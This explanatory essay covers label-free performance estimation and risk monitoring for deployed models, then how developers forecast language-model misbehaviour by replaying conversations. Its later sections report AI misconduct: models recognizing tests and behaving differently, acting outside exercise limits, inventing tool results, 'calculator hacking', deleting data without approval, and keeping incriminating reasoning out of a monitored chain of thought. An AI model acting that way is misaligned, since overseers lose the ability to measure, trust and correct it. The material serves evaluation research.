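Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, fit a separate correction for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. This also lets them estimate measures other than accuracy, which is useful because accuracy can approach 100% even if a model never detects a rare disease. They report 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. But the corrections come from source data, so the estimates depend on those corrections also holding for the target data.

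**Agreement methods** compare the answers of several models. When the models' source and target accuracies follow a straight line, the rates at which pairs of models agree often follow the same line. A tester can measure agreement without labels and use it to estimate the line. The method fails when models make the same mistakes. For example, two models that both rely on whether a test was ordered will agree about every patient once the hospital tests everyone, even though both are wrong about half of them.

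**Optimal transport** can compare the mix of the model's answers on the target data with the mix of true outcomes in the source data. If half the source patients were sick, that share has not changed, and the model labels every target patient sick, then at least half of its answers must be wrong. This gives the right error rate when clinicians test everyone. But when they test at random, the model still labels half the patients sick, so the two mixes match and the simplest version of the method estimates an error rate of zero when the true rate is 50%. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also uses the training outcomes as the reference. Most of its estimates were within ten percentage points of the true error rate, but the reference is appropriate only while the mix of outcomes stays similar.

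A tester can also train a second model to predict accuracy from past evaluations. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) do this for models that were not in those evaluations, using statistics that describe the shift. For images, they generated the training examples by editing lighting, backgrounds and other details while keeping the correct label. A predictor trained this way has little opportunity to learn how accuracy changes when the same input starts to have a different outcome.

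### How well the estimates do

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by estimated and by true accuracy and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table shows results on six of the datasets for Garg and colleagues' threshold method, agreement, and a version of optimal transport.

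| Target data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Optimal transport | Average of ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Waterbirds photographed on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 0.06 |
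| Worst group of chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | −0.25 |

One of the ten scores lowers the averages for the easier datasets because it mostly fell as accuracy rose. Without it, the average for corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs rises from 0.75 to 0.92. Still, no method was reliable on every dataset. Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if its correlation exceeds 0.7. The confidence threshold was effective on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement on 20, but no method was effective on three of the datasets.

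The negative correlations are the most worrying, because a developer who trusted such an estimate would tend to pick the worse models. Yu and colleagues note that the optimal transport methods assume only a small change in P(Y), which fails badly when the target contains only waterbirds. If waterbirds were a minority in the validation images, a model that correctly recognizes more of them gives a mix of answers further from the expected one, and so receives a lower performance estimate.

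The benchmark mostly measures whether a method can rank different models on one dataset. But a hospital usually has one model and wants to know its accuracy this month, and even a correlation of 0.99 would not show whether that model is still at least 68% accurate.

### When the source labels are incomplete too

A hospital's old records may also lack outcomes for many patients, typically because nobody ordered the test that would have revealed them. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this and for covariate shift together. Their formula is

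R_Q(f) = E_P[ q(X)/p(X) × D/π(X) × loss ]

where p and q are the frequencies of an input in the source and the target, D is 1 if the source records include the patient's outcome and 0 otherwise, and π(X) is the probability that they do. The first ratio adjusts for the new mix of patients and the second for the missing outcomes.

Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of young patients and 30% of old ones. Half of the source patients are old, but the hospital learned the outcome for 80% of young patients and 20% of old ones. At the target, 70% of patients are old.

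| Correction | Estimated error rate at the target |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| New mix of patients only | 17% |
| Missing outcomes only | 20% |
| Both | 24% (the true rate) |

The tester has to estimate the ratios, and small errors in them can have large effects. Ulichney and Coston reduce this problem by first predicting the model's loss for each target patient, then using the weighted source cases only to correct those predictions. They tested the estimator on intensive-care records from several American hospitals, with simulated outcomes so they knew the true error. It had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from the source's. At one of the three, however, the results were too uncertain to show which method had the smallest overall error.

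The formula requires four assumptions. Among patients with the same inputs, whether the outcome is recorded must be unrelated to what it is. P(Y | X) must be the same in source and target. Every kind of patient must have some chance of a recorded outcome, and no kind can be vastly more common at the target than in the source. The data cannot confirm the first two. In simulations that violated either of them, every estimator became more biased as the violation grew. The first would fail, for example, if a clinician orders a test because a patient looks ill and the records do not include how patients look.

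### Fewer active customers, or a failed join

The choice of assumption matters most when two ordinary events look the same in the data. In Leest and colleagues' music streaming example, one event was a real fall in listening and the other was a failed database join, which replaced customers' recorded activity with zeros.

The F1 score that they estimate combines precision with recall, the share of actual cancellations that the model predicts:

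F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. An invented example shows how it can respond to a change in customers and to a failed join. Of 1,000 customers, 800 are active, of whom 5% cancel, and 200 are inactive, of whom 40% cancel. A simple model predicts that every customer recorded as inactive will cancel. The number recorded as inactive then rises to 600, either because more customers have become inactive or because the join fails for a random half of all customers.

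| | Before | Customers really less active | Failed join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as inactive | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Actual cancellations | 120 | 260 | 120 |
| Cancellations the model predicts | 80 | 240 | 100 |
| Precision | 40% | 40% | 17% |
| Recall | 67% | 92% | 83% |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

Importance weighting always produces the middle column of results, because it assumes that 40% of customers recorded as inactive will cancel. Optimal transport, as Leest and colleagues used it, always produces the results for the failed join, because it keeps the old outcomes. When they applied either method to the wrong event, its estimate was therefore worse than assuming that F1 had not changed.

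Their remedy is to reproduce any logged fault on old customers whose outcomes are known.

1. Record for each customer whether the join succeeded.
2. Find the share of failures in the current data.
3. Make the same share fail in the old labelled data, and fill in zeros just as the software does.
4. Reweight the old customers to match the current ones, using only values that the fault did not affect.
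5. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

Running the test again without the fault shows how much a repair would help. When a change in customers and a missing-data fault occurred together in the churn data, the average error in estimated F1 was 0.07 with this procedure, 0.10 with importance weighting alone and 0.16 with optimal transport. On a loan dataset with missing values, however, assuming that F1 had not changed gave a slightly more accurate estimate than the procedure did.

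Leest and colleagues also followed the churn model through twelve weeks in which labels arrived 37 days late and five simulated faults appeared and disappeared. In week 6, the join failed for many customers, but repairing it would have improved performance little. A less conspicuous change in how the software coded payment methods did more harm. In week 8, performance fell sharply as the cancellation rate nearly doubled. This fall occurred even without the simulated faults, and the procedure missed it. Replaying faults helps only with faults that somebody has logged, and reweighting on the available inputs does not capture every change in customers.

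### Why detecting a shift does not show harm

Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when the distribution of inputs changes. This is easy to check, but it doesn't measure whether the model is still accurate. Such a system would raise an alarm if the hospital started testing 90% of the sick and 44% of the healthy, even though the rule would be no less accurate. It would miss a switch to testing at random, which would make the rule less accurate.

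Shifts of similar size can also change a model's error rate in opposite directions. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) trained a model on Californian census data to predict income. The average inputs in South Dakota and Washington, DC, differed from California's by comparable amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

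### Monitoring risk as labels come in

Once labels start to arrive, even late, the hospital can test for harm directly. But repeating a standard test every week increases the chance of a false alarm. If the true risk is exactly at the limit and each weekly test on new patients has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, offer a test that the hospital can check as often as it likes. It raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that

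R_Q(f) > R_P(f) + τ

where τ is the loss the user will tolerate.

1. Choose τ and the highest acceptable probability, δ, of ever raising a false alarm.
2. From labelled source cases, calculate an upper confidence bound on the source risk, with at most a δ/2 chance of being too low.
3. Each time target labels arrive, calculate a lower confidence bound on the target risk. This must come from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds with at most a δ/2 chance that any of them is ever too high.
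4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus τ.

A false alarm can happen only if one of the two sets of bounds is wrong, so its probability is at most δ however long the monitoring lasts. The method makes no assumption about the type of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on handwritten digits with several kinds of distortion, treating a ten-point rise in the error rate as harmful. Moving the digits was the only distortion that was consistently harmful, although people would arguably find it the least disruptive.

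For the hospital's rule, with a source error rate of 27% measured on 10,000 patients and a tolerated loss of five points, the alarm limit is about 33%. Cao gives a formula for roughly how many labels the fastest valid monitor needs:

log A / h(r), with h(r) = r log(r/0.33) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/0.67)

where r is the new error rate and the chance of a false alarm within the first m labels is at most m/A. With A = 100,000, the monitor needs about 190 labels if the error rate has risen to 50%, 1,070 if it has risen to 40%, and 12,900 if it has risen to 35%. Serious harm therefore shows up quickly, while harm just above the limit can go unnoticed for a long time.

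If risk drifts instead of jumping once, the test tracks the average risk over all target cases so far, which can hide a late deterioration. Suppose the error rate is 27% for 5,000 patients and then rises to 50%. The running average passes 33% only after about 1,800 more patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any of them does. This reacts faster to a late change, but the guarantee then covers the average time until a false alarm instead of the chance of ever having one.

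The labeled cases also have to represent the cases the model is used on. If the hospital learns outcomes only for patients who had a test, the monitor will measure risk among those patients and miss sick patients who weren't tested.

### When to buy a small labelled sample

If outcomes will arrive within days, waiting for them may be cheaper than paying clinicians to review charts. If outcomes take months, or never arrive for some patients, the hospital should continuously pay for labels on a small random sample, because some harmful changes can't be detected from the inputs. A shift in the inputs is then a good reason to pay for more labels.

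Cao tested this combination on two census tasks. One monitor requested labels in bulk when the inputs shifted, but raised alarms based only on the labels. Monitors that ignored the inputs took 3.4 to 4.6 times as long to detect a harmful shift when they could label 1% of cases under normal conditions, and 12 to 19 times as long when they could label 0.2%. But when errors increased without any shift in the inputs, the input-triggered monitor often failed. On one task, at the 0.2% rate, it failed to detect the change within 200,000 cases in all 500 runs. Adding some regular labelling reduced the misses to 49. The input-triggered monitor also requested more than 99% of all labels after the harmless shift to Washington, so a hospital should limit labelling after a shift as well as before it.

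Labels are most valuable when plausible explanations lead to different decisions. When the share of patients with a test rose from 50% to 60%, the hospital could be missing 90, 108 or 194 sick patients per 1,000, depending on the explanation. If it can accept up to 150, it only needs to know whether the cause is label shift, which implies 194. Labeling a random sample of 100 patients would probably settle this, because 72% of them should be sick under label shift and at most 55% under the other two explanations. Telling 90 from 108 would take more than a thousand labeled patients and wouldn't change the hospital's decision.

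The hospital needs roughly 300 randomly chosen patients to estimate accuracy to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Rare outcomes require many more. Suppose a tester wants prediction sets that cover 90% of the cases in each of two classes, with 95% confidence. Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 42 labelled cases of each class before it can do better than including that class in every set. If 2% of patients have sepsis, the hospital would have to review about 2,100 random charts to find 42 cases. It can find them sooner by reviewing a larger share of the high-risk patients, but it must then record each patient's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

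## Testing language models against the use they will meet

The input to a language model such as those behind ChatGPT is the whole conversation so far, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's own earlier answers and the results of any tools, such as a web search. This input depends on who uses the product, what tasks they bring, how they word their requests, which tools the developer connects and what those tools return. A new release can change several of these at once. People may bring harder tasks to a more capable model, and the new model also changes its own later inputs through its earlier answers.

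Most requests have no single correct answer, so testers use a grader, often another language model with written instructions, to mark each response as acceptable or as misbehaviour. With 0/1 loss, the risk is the share of responses that the grader marks as misbehaviour. Like any claim about stability, a claim about this rate must specify the product, users and period it covers.

### How much the users matter

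In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how a model trained on some people's prompts performs on other people's. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Their framework, LENS, splits the English opening prompts by time, place and user group. It groups users by when they first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day.

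LENS has 192 settings, each pairing a training set with test prompts from a later month, another group or another place. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. In each setting, they compared the fine-tuned model with a version of its base model trained on data from the same source as the test prompts. This is the usual way to allow for prompts that are hard for any model. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read both models' answers to 100 new prompts per setting and picked the better answer to each.

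| What differs | Settings | Similarity of the prompts (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

MAUVE is close to 1 when two sets of texts are alike and close to 0 when they barely overlap. Random samples of WildChat prompts score 0.96 against each other, so all three kinds of split changed the prompts considerably.

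The loss rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the model lost. It averages 73%, which does not mean that performance fell by 73%. Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose 42%, so a loss rate of 44% for time is only a small disadvantage. The rate also does not measure the size of the difference, since a model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison.

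The figure for time is not directly comparable with the other two. In the time settings, the comparison model was trained on a sample of all months up to the target month, so for a late month only a small part of its data came from the target, whereas in the other settings all of it did. This may be why a model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on prompts from California, even though those two sets were about as similar (0.54) as the average pair in the time settings. Repetition could also contribute, because high-volume users often reused a template and Seegmiller and Preum removed only exact duplicates. A model trained on a group's prompts may therefore have seen close variants of that group's test prompts.

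The results are a warning to a firm that fine-tunes a small model on data from one set of customers and then offers it to another. They are weaker evidence about large general-purpose assistants, which learn from much more varied data.

### Why hand-made tests measure something else

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on prompts they wrote or selected to be difficult. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, come from real conversations in which its earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on these prompts with how often the same graders flagged real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.1 produced disallowed hateful content on 15.9% of the relevant Challenging Prompts, but in only 38 of every 100,000 responses in ordinary use.

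Safety tests deliberately differ from ordinary use, because a random sample of requests would contain very few dangerous ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with one of its later models, warns that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent average use. Because of how the prompts are selected, a model can also score better on the test without misbehaving less in use. Suppose an old model and a new one each misbehave on one prompt in 1,000, but on different prompts, and each always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the test consists of prompts on which the old model misbehaved, the old model gets the worst possible score and the new one a perfect score, although they misbehave equally often in use.

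Something similar may have happened with GPT-5.2. Its rate of hateful content on the Challenging Prompts was less than a seventh of GPT-5.1's (2.1% against 15.9%), but its rate in ordinary use only halved. A test can also be too easy to show any change. On extremist content, four successive models each scored 0.0% on the Challenging Prompts, while their rates in use were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000.

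### When the model recognizes the test

The "sick if tested" rule has no way of knowing whether a patient belongs to a validation study. A language model often can tell a test from real use, and may then behave differently. Suppose it misbehaves at rate m in conversations it takes to be real and at rate m_T in those it takes to be tests, and let s be the share it takes to be tests. The measured rate is then

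(1 − s) × m + s × m_T

If a model shows the behavior being tested for in 100 of every 100,000 conversations it takes to be real, and in none it takes to be tests, then mistaking 5% of real conversations for tests gives it a rate in use of 95 per 100,000. If it recognizes 99% of the prompts in a hand-made test as tests, the measured rate is 1 per 100,000. Adding more prompts of the same kind makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 95.

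Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, and 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of hand-made tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly involved school assignments or users trying out what the model could do.

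A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, the model explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use.

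Later models more often remark that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Sonnet 5 made such remarks significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Given these rates and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

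A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment, and according to OpenAI, the model attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked them in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. But models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits, so a model's belief that its environment is simulated offers little reassurance.

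Reading a model's chain of thought shows only the reasoning it writes down. OpenAI calls any reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario "metagaming", and notes that this reasoning may not remain legible as training continues.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed real conversations to try to avoid both selected prompts and obvious tests. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

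1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, freeze it, and use it to count how often the behaviour occurs. This rate is the forecast.
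5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers tracked 20 behaviours in about 1.3 million conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The sample covers only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and programmers' direct access to the models, so the forecasts apply to the rest of ChatGPT use.

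Replayed conversations were hard to distinguish from real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. In the formula above, s was therefore nearly equal in the test and in use.

The main trial concerned GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, but they improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts in April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the trial was blind, even though the forecasts it tested were finished after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

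### How well the forecasts did

A developer's simplest question is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Nine of the behaviours also had Challenging Prompts, which gives 27 cases for comparison over three releases.

| Cases | Simulation right about direction | Challenging Prompts right about direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in use changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
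| Smaller changes | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The advantage in the first row is large but is based on few cases. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where their score stayed at 0.0% and so indicated no direction of change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven.

Before a release, the developer doesn't know which rates will change at least 1.5-fold, so it also needs to know how far to trust a forecast of such a change. Based on the published rates, the simulation forecast one in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten. In the other two, it wrongly forecast that GPT-5.2's rates of violent content and of help with violent wrongdoing would fall.

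Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
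| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, reaching 21 times the forecast rate. A forecast that kept GPT-5.2's rate unchanged would have been much closer. But the same approach would have missed a threefold rise in invented tool results, which the simulation predicted almost exactly.

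Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no better than assuming unchanged rates. The researchers had decided in advance to score each forecast p by

−[ K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ] / N

where K is the number of cases among N real responses. The score is low when the forecast makes the observed count likely. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, and the test for an improvement gave a p-value of 0.66. The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The gain on invented tool results and the loss on fabricated facts nearly cancel, and calculator hacking adds a further loss. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation had the smaller error for eight, and among the other nine for only three.

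The forecasts beat rate estimates based on the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory because they had corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, and last year's rates would also separate the common behaviours from the rare ones.

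### Changed prompts or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 once they were available. Write r(new → old) for the new model's simulated rate on the old model's conversations, r(new → new) for its simulated rate on its own, and r(new) for its actual rate. Then

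r(new) / r(new → old) = [ r(new → new) / r(new → old) ] × [ r(new) / r(new → new) ]

The first bracket measures the effect of changed prompts, because it compares two simulations that differ only in the conversations. The second measures the effect of the environment, because it compares simulated with real responses to the same kind of conversation. The two effects can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

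Without the environment error, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live product, and they have since fixed that software. This is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will do.

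The finding that changed prompts have little effect applies only to successive versions of one product. If a release adds a new tool, the old conversations contain no requests that use it, so replaying more of them will not help. Even without a new release, rates changed from week to week, often by more than the typical difference between successive models. The researchers therefore suggest replaying the most recent conversations, although the system prompt also changed during those weeks, which makes the week-to-week comparison less clear.

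Replaying conversations is also limited in measuring rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear twice on average in 200,000 replayed conversations, and has a 14% chance of not appearing at all. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar threshold. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten unknown behaviours at that rate, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%, provided that the search finds every behaviour that appears at least ten times. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4. The only evidence that it would have found a new behaviour is that a retrospective search of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations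 found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

### Coding agents and later releases

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, many of which read or change files. Giving an unreleased model live access during a replay could cause the damage that testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge model had to pick the real version of a task over the simulated one, so with a perfect simulation it would be wrong half the time. At first it was wrong in 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5% once the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

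This realism has been hard to maintain. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that the simulation fooled the judge in 42% of cases, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6%. The judge was a newer model in both cases, so it may have been harder to fool.

The GPT-5.6 card also contains some evidence that results from simulation and real use agree. OpenAI predicted from the simulation that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that release, would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. It then monitored real internal use and found increases of similar size. However, some of the replayed tasks came from internal use of a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A developer who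 wants to check forecasts should therefore preserve the whole simulation as well as the graders.

To test its new model, Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This exclusion doesn't account for any awareness the models didn't express in their reasoning.

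A second concern is that the grader may catch a smaller share of one model's misbehaviour than of another's. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. The two models could seriously misbehave equally often if the monitor caught slightly less than half as large a share of such behaviour by Astra as by Sol. Even if the grader's instructions stay fixed, a new model can change how much evidence of misbehaviour the grader receives.

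### What outsiders can test

People outside a model's developer generally cannot see its users' conversations, as OpenAI researchers acknowledge in a companion post. Williams and colleagues therefore checked whether public data could substitute for them. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models and compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

Estimates from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. With a 2.44-fold error, an estimate of 10 cases per 100,000 could mean a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 24. The WildChat estimates correctly identified which of two models misbehaved less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error from 2.5-fold to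 3.1-fold for behaviours they normally judge from it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An outside group can therefore use public conversations to look for fairly common problems and to compare models from different companies on the same prompts. It should treat small differences between models as inconclusive and the estimated rates as rough. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so the error figures may not apply to models from other companies. The conversations also date from 2023 and 2024, so they contain little of the tool use that coding agents now depend on. To check a forecast, outsiders would still need the developer to publish the rates it finds after release and the graders it used to measure them.
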